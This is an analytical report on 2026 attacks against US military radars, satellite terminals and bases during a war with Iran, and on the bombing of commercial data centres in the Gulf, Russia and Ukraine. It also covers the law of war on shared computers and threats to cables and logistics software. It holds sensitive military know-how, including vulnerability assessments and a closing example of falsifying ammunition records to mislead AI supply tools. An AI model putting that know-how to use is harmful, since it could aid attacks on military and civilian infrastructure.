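While American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran's command network, Iran was attacking the American one, which relied far more on AI. From the first day of the war, Iranian drones and missiles hit radars, satellite terminals, headquarters and parked aircraft at bases around the Gulf. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iranian launches had fallen by more than 90 percent by late March, but that those that continued concentrated on the equipment that American aircraft need to see, communicate and refuel. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Scanlon that the pattern suggested "deliberate doctrine, or something close enough to it". Joe Costa, a former Pentagon planner, pointed out that fixed equipment on the ground is much easier to hit than aircraft in flight.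 Both can be right, since Iran may have wanted to weaken American air power but been able to reliably hit only stationary targets.

### What Iran hit

The most valuable target was an American-made AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar in Qatar, which Qatar bought in a 2013 deal worth $1.1 billion. Its three faces cover every direction and can detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometres away, according to The Aviationist (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed the radar (Army Recognition's *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*). Qatari ministries confirmed only that a drone had targeted an early-warning radar, according to War Defence News' *Iran Claims Destruction of AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* (2026). A satellite image from 3 March shows debris from one face and water left by firefighters on the roof below. Photographs that Al Jazeera published in April show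 burnt components and wiring. The images confirm that the radar was damaged, but not whether it still works. The other two faces may have survived if the equipment inside did (Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar*).

Iran also attacked the smaller AN/TPY-2 radars. THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude, cannot aim without them. The strongest evidence concerns the American radar at Muwaffaq Salti air base in Jordan. A Jordanian source confirmed the damage to ABC News, and the Associated Press later reported that the radar was said to be destroyed. It was one of only 13 that the US Army owned. In the United Arab Emirates, satellite images show hits on two sites that have housed such radars for years. In Saudi Arabia, smoke rose on 1 March from a building that had held one in January, but nobody has shown that the radar was still inside.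 On the public evidence, Iran probably destroyed one of these radars and may have damaged three more.

On 28 February a drone flew into a large white dome at the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. Later satellite images indicated that the domes there covered satellite communications terminals, not a missile-defence radar as people who shared video of the strike had said, according to *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*, from the military technology site TWZ. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* identifies them as AN/GSC-52B terminals, which carried large amounts of military data almost in real time. Losing a terminal cuts a communications link rather than reducing warning, as the loss of a radar would. Iran also hit satellite dishes at Al Udeid in Qatar, Central Command's regional headquarters. Of the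 Iranian strikes, these came closest to directly attacking the flow of data that AI-supported command needs.

On 27 March an attack on Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia hit an E-3 Sentry, an aircraft whose crew tracks other aircraft by radar and directs them in battle. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists it as damaged and cites a report of "a direct hit", while The Washington Post described it as apparently destroyed. Satellite images showed that the Americans had repeatedly parked it in the same place on an unprotected taxiway.

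Two weeks earlier, an attack on the same base had damaged five KC-135 tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. Images also show hits on five groups of fuel bladders (large fabric tanks) at three bases. In the deadliest known strike on American troops, on 1 March, a drone killed six soldiers at a logistics operations centre in the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. The building had little overhead protection.

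Iran also jammed satellite navigation and communications. The Space Review reports up to 80 percent disruption to Starlink in the region, but it does not separate military from civilian users, so the figure does not measure the disruption to American units.

### Why the damage counts differ

Published counts of the damage range from ten to several hundred, mostly because they count different things.

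| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | American and allied radar sites hit by mid-March | At least 10 |
| CSIS | Damaged structures in its own set of overhead images | 122 |
| The Washington Post | Structures and equipment at 15 American sites, to 14 April | 228 |
| Associated Press | Damaging strikes on 26 sites, through August | More than 115 |
| Congressional Research Service | Aircraft lost or damaged in the whole war, to early October | 81 |
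| Central Command | Buildings and structures at bases in eight countries | "Hundreds" |

ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026) covers only radars, including those that belong to allies. The Washington Post's analysis, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), covers everything from hangars to gyms but leaves out radar installations owned and operated by allies, so ABC's ten sites are not simply a subset of the Post's 228. The Associated Press's *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026) counts strikes. One strike can damage several buildings, so its total is lower than the Post's even though it covers more sites and four more months.

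The American government had asked the main commercial satellite companies to withhold images of the region, so the Post's reporters used 128 that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. They confirmed 109 against European satellite data and other sources, set aside 19 as inconclusive and found none that Iran had manipulated. Such images are good evidence that a building was hit. Mark Cancian of CSIS noted that they show no stray craters and concluded that the attacks were precise. The missiles and drones that reached their targets evidently were, but Iran had no reason to publish its failures, so the images cannot show how many others missed.

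CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* puts the damage to the 122 structures at $2.2 billion to $5.1 billion. It then assumes that the rest of the Post's total is similar buildings, raising the estimate to $4 billion to $9.4 billion. But 11 of the Post's 228 items were equipment, and some of the buildings may have been empty. Estimates also depend on whether they count equipment owned by other countries. An early estimate of $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion for the first three weeks includes the Qatari radar only at the upper end, according to To Vima's *The U.S. Military Assets Damaged or Lost in the Iran War*.

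The official figure is the vaguest. Central Command told the Pentagon's inspector general that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings and structures "during the conflict" (Peck (2026), in *Iranian strikes damaged hundreds of US military buildings, dozens of aircraft*). The Associated Press later attributed this damage to April, May and June, the months the inspector general's report covers. Much of it must date from before April, because a ceasefire began on 8 April and the Post had already found more than 200 damaged structures by mid-April.

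The aircraft total is a poor measure of the attacks on bases, because only 15 of the 81 entries clearly describe aircraft that Iran hit on the ground: the E-3, five tankers, eight lightly damaged F-15 fighters and an A-10 attack aircraft.

### How American forces kept operating

Moving out of range protected American personnel better than it protected equipment. Commanders moved most personnel away from the threatened bases at the start of the war. The Fifth Fleet's headquarters relocated to Tampa, Florida, where Central Command has its main headquarters. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that other forces dispersed around the region, often to bases they had not used before. Two regional officials told Reo and colleagues that by the autumn the United States had moved many aircraft, air defences and communications systems out of the Gulf. Iran could still destroy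 buildings in Bahrain, but the staff who had worked in them could continue to issue orders from Florida. The move also left those staff more vulnerable to disruption of long-distance links, which they relied on for all their information about the Gulf.

Other sensors covered part of the lost area. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told ABC News that losing one AN/TPY-2 leaves a defender only "partially blinded", because the remaining radars can share what they detect and help aim each other's interceptors. Warships with the Aegis missile-defence system could fill some gaps, and satellites continued to detect launches. The Pentagon also hurried to replace the radar in Jordan. This is graceful degradation, and a large military can tolerate a good deal of it. But only 16 AN/TPY-2s existed, so sending a replacement to Jordan left another place without one.

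The clearest sign of weakened air defences comes from the Emirates. Through 9 March, about 5 percent of incoming missiles and drones got past the country's defences. On 10 March the share jumped to 25 percent, and the government then stopped publishing complete figures. Damaged radars may have caused the jump, but images show that the two Emirati radar sites had been hit by 1 March, more than a week earlier. A shortage of interceptors, a different mix of weapons or one unlucky day could also explain it. An Israeli television report that damaged radars had delayed missile warnings is even weaker evidence, since TWZ could not trace the claim to an original source.

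The war used up interceptors faster than any other spare capacity. CSIS estimates that by 8 April American forces had fired at least 190 THAAD interceptors (53 percent of the stock) and 1,060 Patriot interceptors (43 percent), which would leave about 170 THAAD and 1,400 Patriot interceptors. The Associated Press' *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026) reports that the inspector general found "strategic inventory shortfalls" and that experts expect contractors to need about three years to refill the stocks. Poorer warning would probably make the shortage worse, because a battery that detects a missile late has less time to check whether its first shot worked before it fires a second.

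American forces also benefited from Iran's weakness. Iranian missile and drone attacks declined by 80 to 90 percent after the first days, so the damaged network had far less to track. The same radar losses would have been much harder to handle if Iran had kept firing at full strength.

### Did AI-supported targeting or logistics slow down?

There is no good public evidence that the Iranian strikes substantially reduced the American military's ability to find and attack targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, reported that American forces had fired 13,629 munitions at more than 13,000 targets by the ceasefire. CSIS counts 39 days of active combat, so the average was about 315 targets a day, excluding the heavy first day. A force that had lost its ability to find targets could hardly have kept up that rate, and CSIS finds "little evidence that Iranian attacks materially restricted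 U.S. operations".

A five-week average could still hide a serious interruption. If the strikes on satellite terminals had halved the rate for three days, the total would have fallen by fewer than 500 targets, or about 4 percent. Daily totals would show such an interruption, and the time between detecting a launcher and striking it would show it more clearly. The Pentagon has published neither, nor any record of when the Maven system was slow or unavailable. The Space Review gives a fairer summary than either government when it calls the effect on the American network unclear.

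Maven was also partly protected from the loss of the radars in Qatar and Jordan, which watch for incoming missiles, because much of the imagery it searches comes from satellites and drones. Central Command fed Maven from so many sources that the system could lose several and keep most of its data, provided the data links survived. The United States had also lost at least 45 Reaper surveillance drones by August, which may have mattered more. A Reaper can watch an area for hours, and analysts need that to find a launcher that leaves its tunnel only to fire. Central Command still had satellites and crewed aircraft, though, and no published figures show that the drone losses slowed targeting.

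The inspector general's report counts more than 1,500 transport flights, with a surge to between 30 and 40 a day directly into the region. Supplies evidently kept moving after the strike on Shuaiba. However, the number of flights does not show how well supplies were managed, because a staff that had lost track of its stores might fly more missions. The known shortages of interceptors and advanced missiles came from heavy use and slow production.

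### The American response

The public record contains little sign that losing sensors and links made American forces escalate, whether by attacking new kinds of target, relaxing their rules for firing or rushing to finish the war before they lost more. They absorbed most of the damage and moved away from the places that were hit.

The campaign expanded into energy infrastructure in March, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But the timing doesn't connect that change to the radars in particular, and Iran was attacking ships and Gulf energy sites in the same weeks, which gave both sides other reasons to think about oil and gas. The American strikes in July answered Iranian attacks on ships, according to War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?*. Iran then hit American military sites in Arab countries, and both sides increased their attacks. President Trump warned of more strikes, but said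 on 1 August that he would hold off. A Defense Department official cited threats to American forces, shipping and Gulf countries as the three reasons for the strikes after May (The Jerusalem Post). Threats to American forces include attacks on bases, but not specifically the loss of sensors.

Militaries usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders cannot check whether commanders relaxed them. On 2 March, two days after the first strikes on radars, Central Command reported that friendly fire had destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. The Congressional Research Service's list gives no cause. Damage to the network may have contributed, since crews with incomplete information about the airspace are more likely to shoot at the wrong aircraft, but such accidents also happen when every radar works, especially with hundreds of drones and missiles in the air.

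The United States was also restrained towards the nuclear-armed states that helped Iran target American forces. The Post reported that Russia gave Iran intelligence for attacks on those forces. Iran also obtained commercial satellite images from China, and Washington responded by imposing sanctions on several Chinese companies, but it did not jam or attack the satellites. American leaders could still see the battlefield and did not want to fight China at the same time. If they had feared for their command network, they might have done more to stop Iran from getting the images.

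This is evidence that a strong military can lose valuable parts of its network without panicking, but it is weaker evidence about a war between equals. The United States was already bombing hundreds of targets a day, so it had few conventional steps left, and its carriers, long-range bombers and home territory were mostly safe. It had no reason to think it would lose the ability to fight if it waited another week.

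The lasting effect of the strikes was a smaller American presence in the region. Maximilian Bremer, a retired Air Force officer at the Stimson Center, said the United States could either pull troops back, which would limit their ability to fight, or keep the bases as they were and accept more casualties. Two officials told the Post that American forces might never return to the regional bases in large numbers. With a smaller American presence, Iran would gain less from a repeat of the February strikes, but Gulf governments could also become less confident that the United States would defend them.

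### Why a warning radar caused no nuclear alarm

The strike on the early-warning radar in Qatar produced no public sign of a nuclear alert, although such radars are among the targets that writers on nuclear entanglement worry about most. This was mainly because Iran, like Ukraine when it attacked Russian radars, had no nuclear weapons.

The radar's location also helped. The other five radars of its type are in California, Massachusetts, Alaska, Greenland and Britain, according to International Intrigue's *Is Iran targeting US radars, is the strategy paying off?*, and Iran did not attack any of them. The United States therefore lost some warning of missiles in the Middle East but hardly any of missiles heading for its own territory. Iran's purpose was also easy to understand, because it was firing missiles at the Gulf states and wanted more of them to get through.

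China might have exactly the same purpose in a war over Taiwan, which is the case that Acton described as misinterpreted warning. Suppose that American leaders think there is a 1 percent chance that China is about to launch a nuclear strike, and that such a strike would certainly begin with an attack on a warning radar. How alarmed they should be after losing the radar depends on how often a purely conventional campaign would include the same attack. If 80 percent of such campaigns would, the chance of a nuclear strike becomes

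0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8) = 1.2 percent.

If only 10 percent would, it becomes 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the attacker's identity isn't the only thing that matters. With Iran the starting chance was zero, so no attack on a radar could raise it. With China, how much an attack raises the chance depends on whether the radar was an ordinary target for a conventional war.

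By that reasoning, a Chinese strike on Taiwan's warning radar at Leshan would look much like the Iranian strike in Qatar, because it would help conventional missiles reach the island. A strike on the radar in Alaska would be far more alarming, since that radar has much less to do with a battle near Taiwan. The attacks in Russia in 2024 and in Qatar in 2026 may also have made warning radars look more like normal wartime targets. Leaders who lose one would then have less reason to assume that a nuclear attack is coming, but attackers would also be less reluctant to strike them. A government that loses a radar while a nuclear-armed enemy is firing conventional missiles at its forces also has one fewer way to check whether an apparent missile track is real.

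## Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

In the first weeks of the war, Iran hit American military radars and satellite terminals. In March 2026 it also hit Amazon's commercial data centres, and that autumn Russia and Ukraine bombed each other's data centres. Microsoft reported that a Russian missile had struck a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022, so such attacks are not "unique to 2026", as CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) claims, but nobody had attacked data centres in a sustained campaign before. Banks, shops, ministries and sometimes armies rent space on the same computers, so an attacker can nearly always claim that a data centre has a military use, and outsiders can rarely check.

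### Amazon in the Gulf

Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged infrastructure near another in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). AWS rents out computing power and storage. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. CNN dates the first attack on Bahrain to 30 April, but March is more likely because several other accounts agree on it and a ceasefire was in force by late April. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July, after the ceasefire collapsed.

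AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and connections, so that a fault in one should not stop the others. In mid-September the company told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in one particular zone of the three in the Emirates (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It also could not restore data kept only in Bahrain. The damage there covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Haranas attributes the losses to the March strikes, but the July attack may explain part of the damage in Bahrain. AWS said that most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

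Availability zones work well against accidents, which rarely strike several at once. If each of three zones had an independent 1 percent chance of burning down in a year, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But an attacker who wants to shut down the region will aim at all of them. If each attack had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance of losing all three would be one in eight. A customer with copies in two zones in Bahrain could still have lost both, while a single backup in Europe would have survived.

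### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia damaged one of Kyiv's main data centres in July 2026 and began attacking data centres systematically in September. On 23 September, its drones caused internet problems for about 100,000 households in and around the capital (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). The provider Utels restored service to most of its customers within about two hours, while another provider temporarily lost nearly half its network. By 8 October, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed the data centres of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

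Ukraine then attacked the data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a taxi service and much of the country's cloud computing.

| Date (2026) | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Russia | Several sites in Kyiv | Internet problems for about 100,000 households |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites |
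| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several television channels interrupted |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Site taken offline |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Extent of damage unclear |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Extent of damage unclear |
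| 19 October | Russia | Datagroup | One site destroyed beyond repair; services continued from backups |

Sberbank is Russia's biggest bank, and VKontakte is the country's equivalent of Facebook. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Sberbank site is still under construction.

After the first strike, the connectivity of Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). The disruption spread from Yandex's own file storage and email to companies that rented its servers, including Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and T-Bank. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings (ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, 2026). Yandex had practised for losing one data centre, but Ukraine hit three in four days. On 9 October the company said it was very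 difficult to estimate when the equipment would work again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026).

Kyiv called the attacks on Yandex's data centres retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets (Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). President Zelensky did not claim the attacks, but said "we always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala (2026), in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). The attacks also had an economic purpose, since Ukraine had spent months bombing refineries and the warehouses of online retailers.

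Russia's defence ministry gave a military reason for the strikes, saying that the Ukrainian data centres "process and transmit intelligence data" for the armed forces (Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026)). The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!" The joke makes more sense if the intended victims were ordinary internet users rather than soldiers processing satellite images. The founder of MiroHost, a hosting company whose facility Russia destroyed, thinks the aim is to disrupt business and spread panic (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). Russia could have both motives, because a strike that causes panic may also cut off a government ministry.

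### What is known of military use

None of the attackers has published evidence that a data centre it hit was doing military work at the time.

| Target | The attacker's stated reason | Public evidence of military use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Emirates and Bahrain | Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence | The company has Pentagon contracts, but nothing ties them to these sites |
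| Sites in Kyiv | They serve Ukraine's defence ministry and intelligence agencies | None that outsiders have verified; Ukraine calls them civilian |
| Yandex sites | Retaliation | Two house supercomputers that train AI, with no proven military role |
| Sberbank site | Part of the same retaliation | None |

Iran gave its reason after the July attack on Bahrain. Early in the war, the Revolutionary Guards had also published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike, including some owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Amazon is linked to the Pentagon through a $9 billion military cloud contract that it shares with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the contract does not show what ran on the servers in Bahrain. Secret targeting data must be kept on computers cleared to hold it, so it is unlikely to have been stored at an ordinary commercial site, though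 contractors' records or unclassified supply data could have been.

Russia named its targets in Ukraine more precisely but offered no more proof. On 6 October its ministry listed four data centres that it said the Ukrainian military used (Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026)). On 2 December it said it had hit a regional centre in Dnipro that gave Ukrainian forces the fast internet they needed to process intelligence and satellite images (Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026)). This is the most specific claim of the year, and it describes a function that AI-supported command depends on, but it comes only from the ministry that ordered the strike. Ukraine's army uses the civilian internet, and some of its traffic surely passed through Kyiv's exchanges, but almost every telephone mast in the country also carries some military traffic.

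Ukrainian sources have said little to suggest that Yandex's Kaluga data centre had a military use. The drone maker Fire Point, which said its aircraft had hit the site, described it as Yandex's largest data centre and gave its electrical capacity. On the same day, Ukraine's General Staff announced strikes on missile and rocket-fuel facilities, whose military purpose was obvious (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026)). Zelensky later suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of Russian bots on social media, but others soon disputed this.

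### A lawsuit in Mississippi

The most detailed official account of what AI computing does for a military came from a US pollution lawsuit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has data centres near Memphis that draw electricity from a power plant across the state line in Mississippi, and the plaintiffs argue that the operation is illegal and pollutes the area. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and supported its motion with a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief.

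Stanley wrote that xAI's model, Grok, had helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. He said that Grok works inside the Maven system, whose users process nearly two billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. He argued that if the power plant closed, xAI would lose capacity to train later versions of Grok and the Pentagon's "ability to meet its national security mission" would suffer (Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*).

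This is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it depends on the data centres. Stanley did not explain what Grok contributed to any of the 2,000 strikes. He predicted harm to future models, but the version already in Maven runs on a secret network and might keep working for months if the plant shut down. The government also had a reason to make the data centres sound indispensable, since it wanted to win the case.

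The argument is still awkward for Washington, because Iran's case against Amazon also rests on the premise that a private company's computers are part of the American war effort. An enemy could now quote the Pentagon to justify attacking an AI data centre, although a motion in a pollution case does not decide whether such an attack is lawful.

### The law on shared computers

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, though governments widely accept its basic rules on targets as binding custom.

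Under the protocol, an attacker may strike an object only if it is a military objective. This means the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use, so an unfinished building can qualify if the army plans to move in. If in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

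The law has no middle category for objects with both civilian and military uses. If one military customer makes a data centre a military objective, the whole building generally becomes a lawful target, unless the attacker can hit the military part alone. Protection for the other customers then depends on the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Courts would judge the attacker on what it could reasonably have known beforehand, not on the outcome.

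The first test is hard to apply to cloud computing because software can move a customer's work from one building to another in minutes, and a server used to plan air strikes looks the same from the outside as one used to process taxi bookings. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN, "They don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" A contract with the cloud company shows that the army could have been using a given site, but not that it was doing so on the night of the attack.

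Backups affect the second part of the test as well as proportionality. Suppose that an army rents 200 of a data centre's 10,000 servers and keeps a running copy of its systems in another country, while a hospital rents 50 and has no copy. If a missile destroys the building, the army switches to its copy and loses ten minutes, but the hospital permanently loses its patient records. The military advantage is tiny and the civilian harm is large, so the strike would probably be unlawful even though the army used the building. An attacker who did not know about the copy might have expected to cripple a headquarters and concluded in good faith that the strike was lawful. Better backups therefore weaken the legal case for bombing a data centre, but only if the attacker knows about them.

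Lawyers also disagree about which harms to count. The rule covers damage to civilian "objects", but the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of the law of cyber operations, records a majority view among its experts that data are not objects. On that view, the loss of the hospital's records counts only through its consequences, such as patients' deaths. Lost wages and cancelled court hearings, which are typical effects of hitting a data centre, hardly count at all. In most of these attacks the buildings held few people. The clearest danger to life was in Ukraine, where people receive missile warnings over the internet. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha accused Russia of targeting the data centres to stop those warnings. Anyone planning such a strike would have to count the people who might not reach a shelter without a warning.

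Ukraine's legal position on Yandex is weak. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Kyiv cannot by themselves make Yandex's servers a lawful target. Ukraine would have to show that Yandex contributed to Russian military action. It might succeed, because Russian forces could be using Yandex's maps, cloud storage or AI models, but it has not published such a case. The United States reads the law more broadly and accepts some targets that only sustain an enemy's war economy. Many other governments and legal scholars reject that reading, under which most large companies would be lawful targets.

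### Did any military lose command capacity?

There is no public evidence that these attacks slowed a military's decisions. American forces kept up a high rate of strikes on Iran until the April ceasefire, weeks after the first Amazon sites went down. In Ukraine, front-line units communicate mainly through Starlink, and the government keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, said that the Russian strikes could not cut Ukraine off from the internet completely. The strikes may have hindered staff officers and supply depots in the rear, but Kyiv would have strong reason to conceal this, so the lack of reports is only modest evidence that it didn't happen.

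Eight days after Ukraine hit the third Yandex site, Russia destroyed the Datagroup centre with ballistic missiles. This suggests that Russia's missile forces could manage without whatever Yandex does for the military. Ukraine's strikes could have had more effect on work that needs fresh data, such as sorting drone footage, but nobody outside the Russian military knows whether Yandex's computers did any such work.

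The damage may matter more for the AI that Russia can build later. The Sasovo site houses two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and all three run on American Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that the loss "effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations agrees that it will slow Russian AI but points out that Russia was already well behind. One Kremlin-aligned university estimated the gap at three to five years. It is also uncertain whether the supercomputers themselves burned. If they did, the Russian army might feel the effect in 2028, too late to disrupt an offensive this winter.

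### From one strike to the next

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres led to Ukrainian attacks on Russian ones within about two weeks. This horizontal escalation was deliberate on both sides, with Ukraine attacking a type of target that Russia had already treated as legitimate. It involved none of the mechanisms that pessimists usually fear from attacks on command networks, such as forces firing early because they might lose a network, leaders being unable to see what is happening, or units escaping control.

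Attacking data centres was also a small step for Russia and Ukraine, which were already bombing each other's energy supplies. Russia had attacked Ukraine's power grid for years, and Ukraine had caused a fuel crisis in Russia by striking refineries. A first strike on a data centre would be a bigger step between countries that had so far spared civilian infrastructure.

Retaliation did not end the Russian campaign. Russia destroyed the Datagroup site on 19 October and claimed the hit in Dnipro in December. The threat of a reply may have made Russian attacks less frequent, but there was no recorded pause. Ukraine has little reason to stop either, because it loses less in each round. Its government and companies had backups, some of them abroad, so Datagroup could keep serving clients after losing a building. Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia, which protects the state against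 foreign access but keeps the copies within range of Ukrainian drones. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, says Russia also lacks the air defences to cover such a large country.

The campaign may have reached NATO territory on the evening of 23 September, when a fire damaged electrical equipment at a Starlink ground station in central Poland that helps connect Ukraine. Polish authorities suspected arson and investigated possible sabotage, but had not established a Russian role.

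In the Gulf, both sides also attacked data centres. The United States responded to Iran's strikes by attacking an Iranian data centre, CNN reports, and the two countries together had hit at least five by early August. These attacks are a small part of the war. Iran's strikes did the most harm to third parties, namely the Emirates and Bahrain, which had not joined the war, and Amazon's customers there, who were even less involved.

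### Threats to cables and AI campuses

Iran has threatened to go further if the war resumes at full strength. In October its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that American-linked data centres and AI facilities across the Gulf could be targets. A general in the Revolutionary Guards then named seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz. A Guards spokesman called cables "legitimate new targets" (Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack undersea cables in the Strait of Hormuz*). Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that detailed plans existed, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs.

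Damage to the cables in the strait would barely affect the world's internet. Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography. Cables in the Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies could help attack them, carry about 3 percent of global demand and around a tenth of the traffic between regions, but Tehran has not publicly threatened them. The Gulf states would suffer more than the rest of the world, though they also have connections over land.

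Seabed cables could matter more to the American command network than Amazon's data centres did. The Fifth Fleet's relocated staff depend on long-distance links, and Iran has already damaged some of the region's military satellite terminals. The share of military traffic that runs through the cables is not public. If it is large, cutting them would disrupt American headquarters and Gulf banks at once, and commanders might have trouble telling which Iran had meant to hit.

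The danger also depends on whether Iran threatens to cut cables in retaliation or pre-emptively. In October, Iran threatened to cut the cables if the United States and Israel attacked again. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks the aim is to frighten Gulf governments and company executives into restraining President Trump. This is ordinary deterrence, and it works only if Iran leaves the cables alone in the meantime. In August, however, Iranian officials had told the Wall Street Journal of plans for pre-emptive strikes on cables. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the officials publicised the plans to coerce Washington and restore deterrence, even if they were seriously considering such strikes. A pre-emptive threat is more dangerous than a conditional one because the other side cannot protect its cables by holding back, and may decide to strike first at the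 Iranian units involved.

Iran's threats may already be affecting where companies build data centres. The sites it has threatened by name include Stargate UAE, an AI campus first planned to cover ten square miles, which is reportedly under review. Insurers have raised their prices for data centres, and some will not cover the risk. Iran can therefore put pressure on its neighbours' AI plans without attacking another data centre, as long as investors believe it would.

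## Intrusions into military supply and transport networks

Unlike the bombing of a data centre, an intrusion into the computers of a port or railway can go unnoticed for years. Armed forces depend heavily on civilian transport and utilities. In a large war, commercial airlines would carry most American troops, and commercial ports and railways would handle much of their equipment. Many bases also buy power and water from local utilities. An enemy who wanted to delay a deployment could attack these suppliers' networks, which are often easier to enter than the military's own.

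The military may not hear about such an attack for some time. In 2014 a US Senate investigation examined contractors for Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves American troops and cargo around the world. It found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the contractors' networks at least 20 times in about a year, and that Transcom knew of only two of these intrusions.

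### Software that directs supplies

When the war with Iran began, Transcom put its data scientists on the floor of its operations centre, next to the officers who direct flights and ships. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the data scientists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all of them inside the Maven system. One app summarises a day's flight and cargo data for the commander in about 15 seconds, showing what moved and what was late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary. Another app searches State Department cables for news that affects Transcom, such as a country closing its airspace.

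The Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of war (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). The Army is paying Palantir $48.1 million to modernise how it manages ammunition (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*).

Tools like these depend on accurate records, many of which come from outside the military. General Randall Reed, who commands Transcom, warned in September 2026 that enemies could manipulate algorithms until logisticians made "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". Suppose an artillery battery has 1,000 shells, fires 100 a day and waits five days for a delivery. The software orders more when the recorded stock falls to 500, so the new shells arrive just as the old ones run out. An intruder then adds 300 nonexistent shells to the record. The software now places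 the order when the battery has only 200 left, and the battery runs out three days before the delivery arrives. Shutting the software down might do less harm, because staff would then have to count the shells themselves.

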